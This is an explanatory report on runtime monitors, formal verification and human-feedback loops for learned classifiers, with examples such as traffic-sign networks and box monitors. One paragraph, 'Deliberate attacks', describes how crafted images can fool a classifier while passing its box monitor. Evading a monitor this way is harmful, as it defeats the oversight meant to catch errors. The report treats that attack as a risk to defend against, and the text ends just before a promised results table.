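# Formal frameworks for human feedback in machine-learning systems that cannot be guaranteed correct

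## Why learned components lack a correctness guarantee, and what is proposed instead

A formal framework for human feedback is a set of precise rules under which a machine-learning system flags inputs it may get wrong, refers them to a person, and changes its later behaviour according to the person's answer. Computer scientists study such frameworks because most machine-learned software lacks a mathematical proof, completed before it runs, that it will do what it should. Engineers can obtain such a proof for railway signalling, for example. In 2021, the computer scientist Anna Lukina wrote that any learned product without such a proof must come with a framework of this kind. How much of the missing assurance a framework restores depends partly on its mathematics and partly on the person giving the feedback.

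### Correct by design

A specification states precisely what a system must and must not do. Software is correct by design when its makers have built it to satisfy its specification on every input the specification covers, or have proved before use that it does.

Suppose a controller manages the water level in a 100-litre tank. The specification requires that the level never rise above 100 litres or fall below 10. Once a minute, the controller reads the level, then opens the inlet valve if the level is under 50 litres and shuts it otherwise. An open valve lets in 5 litres a minute, and users draw between 0 and 3 litres a minute.

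Suppose the level starts between 10 and 100. If it is under 50, the valve is open and the level rises by 2 to 5 litres, so it ends the minute below 55. If it is 50 or more, the valve is shut and the level falls by at most 3, so it ends the minute at 47 or above. Either way the level stays between 10 and 100, so the same reasoning applies to every later minute. These two cases cover every possible reading, including those no tester would have tried. The proof assumes that the valve delivers 5 litres and nobody draws more than 3. If a pipe bursts, the tank runs dry even though the controller still follows its rule.

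A traffic-sign classifier is the part of a vehicle's software that takes a camera image and returns the type of sign in it. The input might be a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which makes 12,288 numbers. The output is one of 43 labels, the number of classes in a standard collection of German road-sign photographs. The classifier is a learned component, meaning that a training procedure fitted its behaviour to labelled examples and nobody wrote its rule by hand. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a network of this sort, with about 1.8 million parameters, that labels 96.45% of German test images correctly. That figure is measured on a sample, so it doesn't show which images the classifier will mislabel on a future drive. Three separate obstacles stand in the way of a proof like the tank's.

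### Nobody can write the specification

A specification for a network that recognizes stop signs must define a stop sign in terms of the network's input, which "label every stop sign as a stop sign" does not do. Galois, a company that works on formal methods (the mathematical analysis of software), asks in a blog post which relation among pixel values makes an image a stop sign and not a tree. An engineer who could write down that relation would have little need to train a network, and Galois's researchers point out that machine learning does best where people have no good definition.

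A proof can show only that a system meets the specification its engineers wrote down, which is a proxy for what they want. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the proxy they put into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). For image classifiers, the designers want a model that classifies any image correctly, but the design specification is a model that misclassifies as few as possible of a given set of labelled images.

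Safety engineers deliberately replace a safety requirement with one they can measure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. This becomes the requirement that each box the software draws be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. An engineer can measure this only on images where somebody has already marked the pedestrian.

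In neural-network verification the usual stand-in is local robustness. Take a photograph x₀ and a small number ε. The network f is robust at x₀ if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x in which no pixel value differs from that in x₀ by more than ε.

This is a real specification, but it covers only a tiny cube of images around a single photograph. It does not cover a different stop sign seen from another angle and in other light.

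### Proof methods scale poorly

Most verification tools work by bound propagation. They pass the whole cube of images through the network and compute a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value. If the limits at the output show that "stop" always outscores the other labels, the property holds. But the limits can be wider than the true range, and they get looser from layer to layer, so the first attempt is often inconclusive. The tool then splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular neuron is on or off, and checks each case separately. Each further split can double the number of cases. A network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good tools skip nearly all of them, but in the worst case the number of cases to check still grows exponentially.

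The yearly VNN-COMP contest shows how much verification tools have improved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%). The table gives that tool's results on seven benchmarks, from the report by Ladner and colleagues.

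| Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for small control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photo classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
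| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Settling a problem can mean disproving the property, as happened with a quarter of the aircraft properties. Network size alone doesn't decide the outcome, since the largest network passed everything while transformers a thousandth of its size left over a third of their problems open. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer problems as proved, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. The breadth of the region a proof covers also matters a great deal. For the control tasks, a proof covers an entire bounded space of two to six variables, which is close to the tank example. For VGG16, it covers variations of one picture, and in some problems variations of a single pixel.

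The traffic-sign problems had the worst results. There were 45, covering three photographs for each of three networks at five values of ε. No tool proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. The sample is only nine photographs, and the networks are a low-power type whose weights are nearly all +1 or −1, so the result does not show that every sign classifier would do as badly. Still, it is a reason not to assume that running a tool will produce a proof.

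Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one such network in the contest report classifies 83.54% of test images correctly, but a verifier could certify only 66.04% as both correct and robust to very small changes. When the permitted changes are four times as large, the figures for a network of the same design are 57.19% and 35.49%.

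The tools also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen returned at least one wrong verdict or unusable counterexample. Agate returned 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late programming error, and even the winner returned one. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Language models are even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a property that must hold for every text up to a given length. The number of texts grows exponentially with that length, and a verifier that can only feed inputs to the model must, in the worst case, try them all. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The paper proposes restricting the inputs to a structured set, such as texts that fit a formal grammar.

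Published results are correspondingly narrow. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked whether GPT-2's next token stays the same under small changes to an input. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples under the more cautious of two safety margins. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified one behaviour at GPT-2 scale, closing quotation marks, but only for a constructed substitute for the model's original mechanism.

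### The world changes after training

Even a complete proof of correctness on past road data would not cover data that differs from it. The German sign network from the contest report scores 96.45% on German photographs, but the same network scores 88.17% on Belgian ones and 81.50% on Chinese ones. The drop comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or calibrated on and the data it receives in use.

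Those foreign scores are also higher than the network would achieve on real roads. The Belgian collection has 62 classes, of which 23 also occur in the German one, and the testers removed the other 39 before measuring. Each of those 39 still appears on Belgian roads and is a novel class, a kind of input that was absent from the training data, so none of the network's 43 labels is correct for it.

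Verification can handle a change that somebody foresaw and modelled. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and verification tools check whether a classifier still reads them correctly. The best tools settled all 72 problems, 64 of them with a proof. This approach doesn't cover a road sign that the transport ministry designs next year, because nobody has modelled it yet.

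### Lukina's proposal

In *Human as the Ultimate Authority in Control*, an essay on the anthropology blog Platypus, Lukina argues that a learned product that is not correct by design "must be accompanied by a formal framework" that connects it to a person and uses that person's feedback to fill the gaps in what it has learned. The essay dates from 2021, since *Data Swarms Revisited*, Platypus' March 2021 introduction to its series, lists it, and its newest reference is from the same year.

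Lukina argues that logic-based formal methods do not scale to the tasks where learning now dominates. In this account, a trained network works reliably in familiar situations but has no procedure for identifying unfamiliar inputs and no way to consult its user before a decision. It therefore tends to give an input from a new group the label of an old one and continue operating. As control passes from people to machines, the people supervising pay less attention, and a failure may become a catastrophe before anyone takes over. Lukina also holds that humans should remain the final authority over decisions that an algorithm suggests, and that they need explanations and an interface they can understand to do so.

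The claim about scale has weakened somewhat since 2021, given what the 2026 tools can do with VGG16. The missing specification and the changing world still support her conclusion. She also assumes, mostly implicitly, that the human knows the right answer, although the essay concedes that the people who train these algorithms are sometimes unsure.

The phrase "must be accompanied by" sets a condition for using an unproved component. It does not mean that meeting the condition is as good as a proof, and it does not quantify the errors that would remain. Elsewhere Lukina asks for algorithms that are correct or "at the very least" wrapped in human-interpretable frameworks, which ranks the frameworks below correctness.

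An engineer may formally prove that a warning program fires whenever a network's internal values leave a recorded range, but the proof does not establish whether wrong labels coincide with values outside that range, which has to be tested empirically. Lukina (2023) acknowledges in the abstract of *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* that such programs may not recognise things beyond their own specification. The abstract also suggests that decision trees approximating a learned controller could serve as specifications for building correct-by-design controllers.

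### The case for proof relative to a model

The "guaranteed safe AI" programme keeps proof as the goal rather than replacing it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification describes what must hold there, and a verifier supplies a proof or comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the model. The tank example fits this definition, with the flow limits as the world model, 10 to 100 litres as the specification, and the two-case argument as the proof. The world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and it should err on the side of caution where feasible.

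One advantage of this approach is that it specifies consequences rather than pixels. "The car never enters the junction without stopping" describes positions and speeds, so nobody has to define a stop sign in pixel values to write it. The guarantee is also in place before the first mistake, whereas a feedback loop can only bring in a human for the cases it detects, so the human's expertise can't help if no warning appears at the junction. The tools are also becoming easier to build. Two people built Vibecheck, the runner-up at VNN-COMP 2026, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it gave no wrong verdicts.

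One benchmark in the contest comes close to applying the idea on a small scale, using a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Nobody can specify runway images directly, so the designers put a second network in front, which generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading error and two variables for the surroundings. These are the combined network's only four inputs. The property to verify is that its output stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula. The best tools settled all 60 problems, 59 of them with a proof.

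But the proof holds only for runway images that the generator can produce. It does not cover snow that none of the four inputs represents. The generator is also a learned component, so much of what lacks a guarantee is now in the generator instead of the controller. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, since errors can enter through observations, memory, dynamics or feedback and then persist through updates.

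More recent work in the same spirit tries to close that gap. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that are open to formal analysis, and should detect and correct deviations from their specifications during operation. It is a vision paper and relies on partial results by others. Lukina also wants to detect deviations in use, so the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. For traffic signs, a model of roads, weather, cameras and graffiti good enough to support a proof looks a long way off, and a feedback loop is the more practical option for now. The guaranteed-safe camp is still right to ask what anyone has proved about the loop, and under which assumptions.

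### The parts of the loop

Suppose a country introduces a sign for lanes reserved for delivery robots after a traffic-sign classifier has been trained. The loop starts when a monitor, a program that runs beside a learned component, warns that an output looks unreliable, for instance because the network's internal values fall outside the ranges recorded during training. The system may then abstain, returning "I do not know" instead of a prediction.

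The system then sends a query, a request for the right answer or action in this one case, to the human authority. This is the person whose answer the framework treats as final. Some papers use the term mentor, expert, teacher or oracle instead, and legal duties of human oversight require someone in much the same position. The reply may come hours too late for a moving car at the junction, so the car also needs a safe default, such as slowing down.

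The reply, which may be a label, an action or an amended explanation, is a correction when it is used to change the system's later behaviour. That change is called the update. In this example, the update could be adding a 44th label and retraining the network, or redrawing the monitor's boxes. Deferral is a looser term for passing one decision to a human, whether or not the system learns from the result.

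The monitor can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning about a correct output, which takes up the human's time unnecessarily. A missed error is a wrong output that raises no warning, so the human is not asked to correct it.

Answer rate and coverage are easy to confuse. The answer rate is the share of inputs on which the system answers rather than abstains. For example, a classifier that labels 900 of 1,000 signs and abstains on the rest has an answer rate of 90%. Coverage applies to systems that return a set of candidates, such as "stop or no entry", and is the probability that the set contains the right one. A useless system can score highly on either measure. A classifier that always returns all 43 labels has perfect coverage as long as no novel class turns up. A classifier that abstains on every image never mislabels a sign, but its answer rate is 0%.

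## How a monitor detects that a network is outside what it learned

A classifier computes a score for each of its labels and returns the label with the highest score, even if none is correct. It may therefore label the new delivery-robot sign "no entry", in the same form as a correct answer. A monitor needs evidence besides the label to detect that the image is unfamiliar.

### Low confidence as a warning

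The cheapest evidence is the network's confidence, which most classifiers compute with a function called softmax. If the scores for n classes are o₁, …, oₙ, the confidence in class i is

e^(oᵢ) / (e^(o₁) + … + e^(oₙ)).

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. The simplest monitor warns whenever the highest value is below a threshold such as 0.9.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the class scores. Scores of 8, 2 and 1 give the first class a confidence of 99.7%, and so do scores of 1, −5 and −6, even though the second input produced a much weaker response for every class. Training doesn't correct this, because it rewards high confidence in the right label of each training image, and no training image belongs to a novel class.

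Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, show the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. They trained a network on three classes, then tested it on 1,000 images from each of those classes and 1,000 from a fourth. Each output is a point in a triangle whose corners represent complete certainty in one class. Most outputs for the known classes lay at the corners or along the edges, and those for the unknown class tended to lie there too. A confidence threshold must therefore be very high to catch the unknown images. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 still performed poorly when the network had few known classes. With two classes, the top confidence cannot fall below 50%, so the researchers also tried rescaling the threshold (0.9 becomes 0.95), but this did not help enough.

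Overconfident predictions on unfamiliar data are still an obstacle to using deep learning where safety matters, according to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025).

### Boxes around hidden values

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling look for evidence inside the network instead. Between the image and the output, a network computes several hidden layers of intermediate numbers, one number per neuron. Their method assumes that in the layers near the output, images of the same class produce similar numbers and images of different classes produce different ones. Given a trained network, they build the monitor in three steps:

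1. Run the labelled training images through the network and record the values at a chosen layer, separately for each class. Leave out the images that the network mislabels.
2. Divide each class's recorded values into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the mean of its points until nothing changes. Raise k until another cluster brings too little improvement.
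3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form the tightest box that contains the cluster.

Clustering keeps the boxes from covering regions that contain no data. Suppose a neuron's value is near 0.1 for half the images in a class and near 0.9 for the other half. A single box around all the values would also include 0.5, which no image in the class produced, but a separate box for each cluster excludes it.

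When a new image arrives, the network predicts a class and the monitor reads the values at the chosen layer. If they lie in one of the boxes of the predicted class, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise it rejects the prediction and the system abstains.

The paper's example is a toy network with two neurons in the watched layer and two classes, here called A and B. Four training images of class A give the box [0.30, 0.52] by [0.45, 0.51]. Five images of class B give the box [0, 0.04] by [0.27, 0.39]. If a new image produces the values (0.03, 0.45) and the network predicts B, the monitor rejects the prediction. The first value is within B's limits, but the second is above 0.39. The monitor would also have rejected a prediction of A, because 0.03 is below 0.30. It checks only the boxes of the predicted class, so it rejects an image with values (0.40, 0.48) if the network predicts B,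 even though that point is inside A's box.

### What the two propositions guarantee

The first proposition in *Outside the Box* is that the monitor never rejects an input used to build it. This holds because the same image always produces the same hidden values, and the box was drawn to contain those values. The guarantee does not cover new images or the mislabelled ones that step 1 left out.

The second proposition covers new images once the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction. This follows almost directly from the definition, because if the network correctly labels an image as a stop sign, its values already lie in a stop-sign box. So if the monitor rejects an image, the image does not belong to the predicted class.

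Nobody can confirm that the boxes have converged for a real classifier, because the condition covers every possible image of a stop sign, and checking it would require a definition of a stop sign that engineers don't have. A finite sample can only show that the boxes have not converged, which happens when a new image enlarges one.

A rough calculation suggests how far off convergence may be. If a box is built from n images and a new image comes from the same source, the new image's value at any one neuron is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. The chance of a new maximum is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), and the same holds for a new minimum. For a box over d neurons, the chance of falling outside is at most 2d/(n + 1). MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has about 6,000 training images per class, and the network in the paper has 40 neurons in its last hidden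 layer, which gives a limit of 1.3%. The German traffic signs average about 900 images per class, and their network has 84 neurons in that layer, which gives 18%. These limits hold only if the images used to build the boxes were not also used to train the network. Engineers usually use the same images for both, and new images may then fall outside more often.

With traffic signs, Henzinger and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 images per class were not enough for the boxes to converge sufficiently, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%.

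Even full convergence would not guarantee any limit on missed errors, the more serious failure, because the second proposition rules out only false alarms.

### Novel inputs inside a box

A box contains infinitely many points, but the training images produced only a handful of them. Class B's box has a corner at (0.04, 0.39). The only training image with a first value of 0.04 had a second value of 0.30, and the only one with a second value of 0.39 had a first value of 0. No training image came near the corner, yet the monitor accepts any image that produces those values and receives the label B. With 40 neurons, a box has 2⁴⁰ corners, about a trillion, so most of them are far from the values produced by any of the 6,000 images used to build the box.

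A tighter shape can exclude such corners. An octagon, in the sense used in program analysis, also limits the sum and the difference of each pair of values. For class B, the largest sum in training is 0.39, and the corner's values add up to 0.43, so an octagon would reject it. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons on MNIST and found that boxes in four layers detected more novelties, raised fewer false alarms and took 2 seconds, compared with 121 seconds for octagons in one layer. Because the number of layers differed, the comparison mostly shows that adding layers improves precision with less computation than adding constraints.

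When monitoring several layers, the monitor accepts an image only if every layer's values are in a suitable box. On MNIST, monitoring more layers led to more warnings, and most of the additional warnings were correct. The benefit was largest when the network had few known classes, since monitoring the last layer alone was already precise enough when there were many.

### Experiments with the box monitor

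The researchers simulated the arrival of novel classes by training networks on only some of a dataset's classes and then testing them on images from all the classes. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset, starting with two known classes and adding more.

They also simulated convergence by enlarging the boxes to include the test images of the known classes, then running the monitor on those same images. The false alarms disappeared, as the first proposition implies, and the detection of novelties often barely changed. The second result suggests that somewhat larger boxes need not admit many more novel inputs. But because the boxes already included the test images, the experiment does not estimate the false-alarm rate on fresh images.

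An engineer can also enlarge the boxes by a fixed proportion. On MNIST, with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging them by 9% was enough to remove every false alarm. That figure comes from the test images and would probably differ for another network.

On a laptop, the monitor checked 10,000 digits in about 2 seconds and 12,630 traffic signs in 9.2 seconds, less than a millisecond per image. Building it for MNIST took about 8 seconds for the boxes and 159 seconds for the clustering. An earlier monitor that records only which neurons are on or off took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to run on the same digits, while monitoring one layer instead of four. It ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

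All the novel inputs in these tests came from the same collection as the known ones, with the same framing and image size. Detecting an unfamiliar digit under these conditions is reasonably similar to detecting a new type of road sign, but it provides little evidence that a monitor would detect images affected by fog or a broken camera.

### From a box to a distance

A box gives the same answer for a point just outside its border and a point far away. The first may be an ordinary image that happens to exceed a recorded limit slightly, while the second is much more suspicious. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger introduced a graded score in *Into the Unknown* (2020). Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Into the unknown*, the extended version, define the distance from a point p to a cluster B with centre c and radius r as

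d(p, B) = maxᵢ |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ.

For each neuron, the monitor takes the gap between the new value and the cluster's centre and divides it by the radius of the cluster's box in that direction. The largest of these ratios is the cluster's score. If the predicted class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest score. It warns when the score is above 1. It divides by the radius because neurons have different scales, so a gap of 0.05 may be trivial for one and large for another. The researchers found ordinary straight-line distance unsuitable for this reason. Before clustering, the 2023 monitor also re-expresses the hidden values along the directions in which they vary most.

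Whether the first proposition holds for this score depends on what "centre" means. If c is the midpoint of the box and r is half its width, the score is at most 1 exactly when the point is inside the box, and both propositions hold. But Kueffner and colleagues run k-means and place c at the cluster centre, which is the mean of the cluster's points. They take r from the bounding box and don't state that the box's midpoint is the cluster centre.

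For example, the mean of the five training points of class B is (0.012, 0.318), but the midpoint of their box is (0.02, 0.33). The radii are 0.02 and 0.06.

| Point | Score from the mean | Score from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.33) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.04, 0.30) | 1.4 | 1 |
| (0, 0.27) | 0.8 | 1 |
| (0, 0.30) | 0.6 | 1 |
| (0, 0.39) | 1.2 | 1 |
| New image: (0.03, 0.45) | 2.2 | 2 |

For example, the first value of the point (0.04, 0.30) is 0.028 from the mean, and 0.028 / 0.02 = 1.4. With the mean as centre, the monitor warns about two of the five images used to build it, so the first proposition no longer holds. The accepted region is the same size as the box but shifted towards the side where most of the points lie. It also accepts points that the box would reject, such as (0.01, 0.26), whose second value is lower than any in training.

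An engineer can easily repair this by using the midpoint, or by measuring the radius from the mean to the farthest training value in each direction. In this example the second option makes the accepted region 68% larger, so more novel inputs could go undetected. In everyday use a few extra false alarms may hardly matter, and the later active-monitoring procedure adjusts the threshold after a human reply. They matter more to anyone who wants a guarantee, because the first proposition was the only one that held without an unverifiable condition.

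A graded score also lets developers retrain the network to improve the monitor. Kueffner and colleagues add the score to the quantity that training minimises, which pulls the images of a class closer together in the hidden layer. Since this could damage the classifier, they weight the two goals according to its current accuracy. With an accuracy floor of 90%, the weight on the distance goal is 0.9 at perfect accuracy, about 0.68 at 95% and zero at 90%. In almost all their tests, the monitor became more accurate while the classifier stayed about as accurate as before. Most of the gain came from catching more novelties, mainly when several novel classes appeared. False alarms sometimes increased, and in one Fashion-MNIST setting they rose by more than the detections did. Unlike the original box monitor, the method requires permission to change the network.

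### Deliberate attacks

The inputs discussed so far are unfamiliar by accident. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021) show in *Hack The Box* that an attacker can also craft images that both fool the classifier and pass a box monitor. Someone who can calculate how each pixel affects the network's output can usually calculate how it affects the hidden values too, and can search for an image that gets the wrong label and stays within that label's box. This is consistent with both propositions, because they concern false alarms and the attack produces a missed error. A system with a box monitor therefore needs separate protection wherever someone has a motive to deceive it.

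### Which monitor suits which novelty

Researchers have proposed many other monitors, but their published results are hard to compare because each paper uses its own set of unfamiliar inputs. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes monitors and tests them on the same kinds of input. It compares 19 monitors on a network trained on MNIST, using a measure called AUROC. This is the probability, as a percentage, that a monitor ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A score of 100 is perfect, and 50 is no better than guessing.

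The table shows four of the monitors. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients that the input would cause in training. ReAct caps unusually large hidden values before it computes a score. Mahalanobis measures the distance from the known classes and accounts for how neurons vary together. Mahalanobis appears twice because Azeem and colleagues ran it on both a graphics processor (GPU) and an ordinary processor (CPU).

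| Input | Softmax | GradNorm | ReAct | Mahalanobis (GPU) | Mahalanobis (CPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random noise | 61 | 89 | 56 | 66 | 55 |
| Digits with increased contrast | 46 | 20 | 51 | 49 | 46 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 56 | 0 | 92 | 100 | 12 |
| Japanese characters | 82 | 84 | 84 | 97 | 50 |
| Clothing | 81 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 48 |
| House numbers | 89 | 63 | 92 | 98 | 54 |
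| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 78 | 0 | 86 | 100 | 47 |
| Digits altered to fool the network | 92 | 100 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

No monitor is best on every row. GradNorm has the highest score of the 19 monitors on noisy digits and the lowest possible score on inverted ones. Softmax confidence does reasonably well on images from other collections, so it has some value as a signal, though a weak one. Nearly every monitor fails on images with increased contrast, where the best score is only 64.

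The two Mahalanobis columns should be identical. They differ because the two processors' rounding differs by up to a millionth, and a standard library function that estimates how neurons vary together turned this into differences of up to 10,000. As a result, a detector that was perfect on photographs became no better than guessing. Rounding can also affect boxes, though far less. Every face of a tightest-fitting box passes through a training point, so a difference of a millionth could put that point outside the box and make the first proposition false. Enlarging the boxes very slightly prevents this.

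Scores far below 50 need careful interpretation, because a monitor that scores 0 separates the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order. Reversing its ranking would make it an excellent detector. The Gaussian monitor, which derives its limits from a bell curve fitted to each neuron's values, scores 6 on photographs, but a tuned version flagged 99% of them in another test in the same paper. Some of the worst scores may therefore reflect how the tool reads a monitor's output more than an inability to detect novelty.

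The box monitor is not in the ranking because it has no single threshold to vary. It was included in the other test, in which the researchers tuned four monitors to detect photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. The box monitor flagged none of the photographs and 1% of the Japanese characters, but raised false alarms on 9% of ordinary digits. A monitor that warned at random 9% of the time would have done better. The Gaussian monitor flagged 91% of the Japanese characters and nearly all the photographs, but it also flagged 29% of ordinary digits.

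The box monitor's bad result comes from one run with randomly chosen settings, which Azeem and colleagues use to argue that monitors need proper tuning. When they instead tuned the same four monitors to detect Japanese characters, the box monitor performed best on noisy digits and on most other distorted digits. It ran out of memory on CIFAR-10.

These tests measure how well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, whereas a feedback loop needs warnings about the network's mistakes. The network may still correctly read a digit whose contrast has been increased. A warning about that digit then counts as a success in the *Monitizer* comparison but is a false alarm for the human who has to answer it. A network can also mislabel an ordinary image, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs may miss the error.

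Manchingal's 2025 thesis finds that there is still no settled way to compare methods that estimate a network's own uncertainty, because different families of methods report different quantities, such as the variance among several networks or the mutual information in a Bayesian model. Manchingal proposes a common measure that balances accuracy against how precise a prediction is. The thesis also develops a network that assigns belief to sets of classes, so it can support "3 or 8" without dividing its confidence between them. In a test with a rotated handwritten 3, this network's uncertainty stayed low up to about 30 degrees and was high beyond that. The thesis reports that the network detects unfamiliar inputs better than traditional approaches do, but developers must train such a network from the start and cannot attach it to an existing classifier.

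Tuning is harder than comparison because it requires examples of the novelty that the monitor should catch. In the *Monitizer* tests, the Gaussian monitor detected noisy digits better when researchers tuned it on photographs rather than Japanese characters, and nobody could have known that in advance. Engineers can collect noisy, blurred and rotated road signs before a car is sold, but not the delivery-robot sign that the ministry hasn't designed yet. For that sign, they have to tune the monitor on substitutes and hope that the real sign resembles them in the hidden layer.

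## How active monitoring asks a human and adapts

When a monitor rejects a prediction, someone has to supply the right answer, and the system has to change or the same warning will come back. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger presented a procedure for this, called active monitoring, in their 2021 conference paper *Into the Unknown*. It uses the distance score to choose which inputs a human should label, then uses the labels to change either the monitor or a copy of the network.

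### One pass through the loop

The extended version of *Into the Unknown* gives the algorithm in pseudocode. In words, it works as follows:

1. Build the monitor from the network and its labelled training data. Set the warning threshold of every class to 1.
2. Take the next input and let the network predict its class.
3. Read the values at the watched layer and compute their distance from the clusters of the predicted class.
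4. If the distance is no greater than that class's threshold, return the prediction. No human sees this input.
5. Otherwise, reject the prediction and send the human a query with the input, the predicted class and the distance.
6. Add the input to the training data with the human's label.
7. Compare the label with the prediction. If they agree, the warning was a false alarm, and the monitor may need adjusting. If they differ, the warning was right, and the network may need retraining.
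8. Go back to step 2, or to step 1 if the network has changed.

Suppose the monitor flags an image that the network labels "no entry". If the human replies that it shows the new delivery-robot sign, the image belongs to a novel class. If the human replies "stop", the network confused two known signs. The monitor's warning was correct in both cases. If the human replies "no entry", the network's label was correct and the warning was a false alarm.

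The algorithm doesn't specify the safe default that a car needs until the reply arrives.

### What triggers a change

A single reply usually changes only the stored data. After a false alarm, the framework adjusts the monitor only if the monitor's precision, the share of its warnings that were right, has fallen below 0.9.

Active monitoring retrains the network once the human has labelled enough images of a new class. The default threshold is 5% of the average number of training images per class, which is 300 images for MNIST and about 46 for the German traffic signs. Retraining also starts if the network's accuracy falls below 95% of the original network's score on test images, which is just above 0.90 for a network that started at 0.95.

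Retraining uses transfer learning, which reuses most of a trained network for a new task. The framework replaces the output layer with one that has an extra label, then trains the modified network on the enlarged dataset. This dataset includes a sample of the old images so that the network can still recognize the old classes. The framework then adds clusters for the new class to the monitor.

The retrained network is a copy that runs beside the original. The researchers intend it to assist the monitor, not to replace the original network, so an engineer still has to decide whether and when the car should use it.

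### Raising the threshold after a false alarm

When the framework adjusts the monitor, it recomputes the cluster centres with the newly labelled data and raises the threshold of the predicted class:

new threshold = old threshold + (distance − old threshold) × required samples / collected samples.

"Required samples" is the number needed to learn a class, and "collected samples" is the number already collected for that class. The image with hidden values (0.03, 0.45) in the earlier example had a distance of 2.2 from class B. Suppose the human confirms that it belongs to B, the old threshold is 1, and the framework requires 300 samples and has collected 600. The new threshold is 1 + (2.2 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.6. This image would still raise a warning, but one with a distance of 1.5 no longer would.

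The ratio is meant to limit the influence of outliers, but it does so only while the framework has collected more samples than it requires. The table shows this for the same image with a requirement of 300 samples.

| Samples collected | Ratio | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 1.12 |
| 600 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 30 | 37 |

With a ratio above 1, the threshold rises past the distance that caused the false alarm, and the published formula has no cap. At a ratio of 37, the monitor would accept almost anything that the network assigns to class B.

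Whether this can happen to a class known from the start depends on whether the "collected" samples include the original training images. The pseudocode adds the human's labels to the same dataset as those images. If the images count, a digit in MNIST begins with about 6,000 samples, the ratio is 0.05, and the threshold rises only to 1.06. If only the human's labels count, the first false alarm could raise the threshold to 361. An engineer implementing the method should cap the ratio at 1 in either case.

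Even with a cap, this rule can only make the monitor more permissive. The framework applies it after a warning, when the distance is above the threshold, so the new threshold is always higher than the old one. No reply from the human lowers a threshold. Raising a threshold from 1 to 1.6 multiplies the area of the accepted region by 2.56 with two neurons, and its volume by about 110 with ten. Some of the added space may contain novel inputs.

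### Experiments on five image collections

The researchers tested active monitoring on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs, and EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. They trained each network on about half the classes and then fed it images from all of them. A program supplied the true labels in place of a human, for at most 5% of the dataset (10% for EMNIST).

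They compared four monitors within the same framework. One used the distance score with its adjustable threshold, one used fixed boxes, one warned when softmax confidence fell below 0.9, and one warned at random. Each cell in the last four columns gives the highest number of classes learned, followed by the average precision over five runs.

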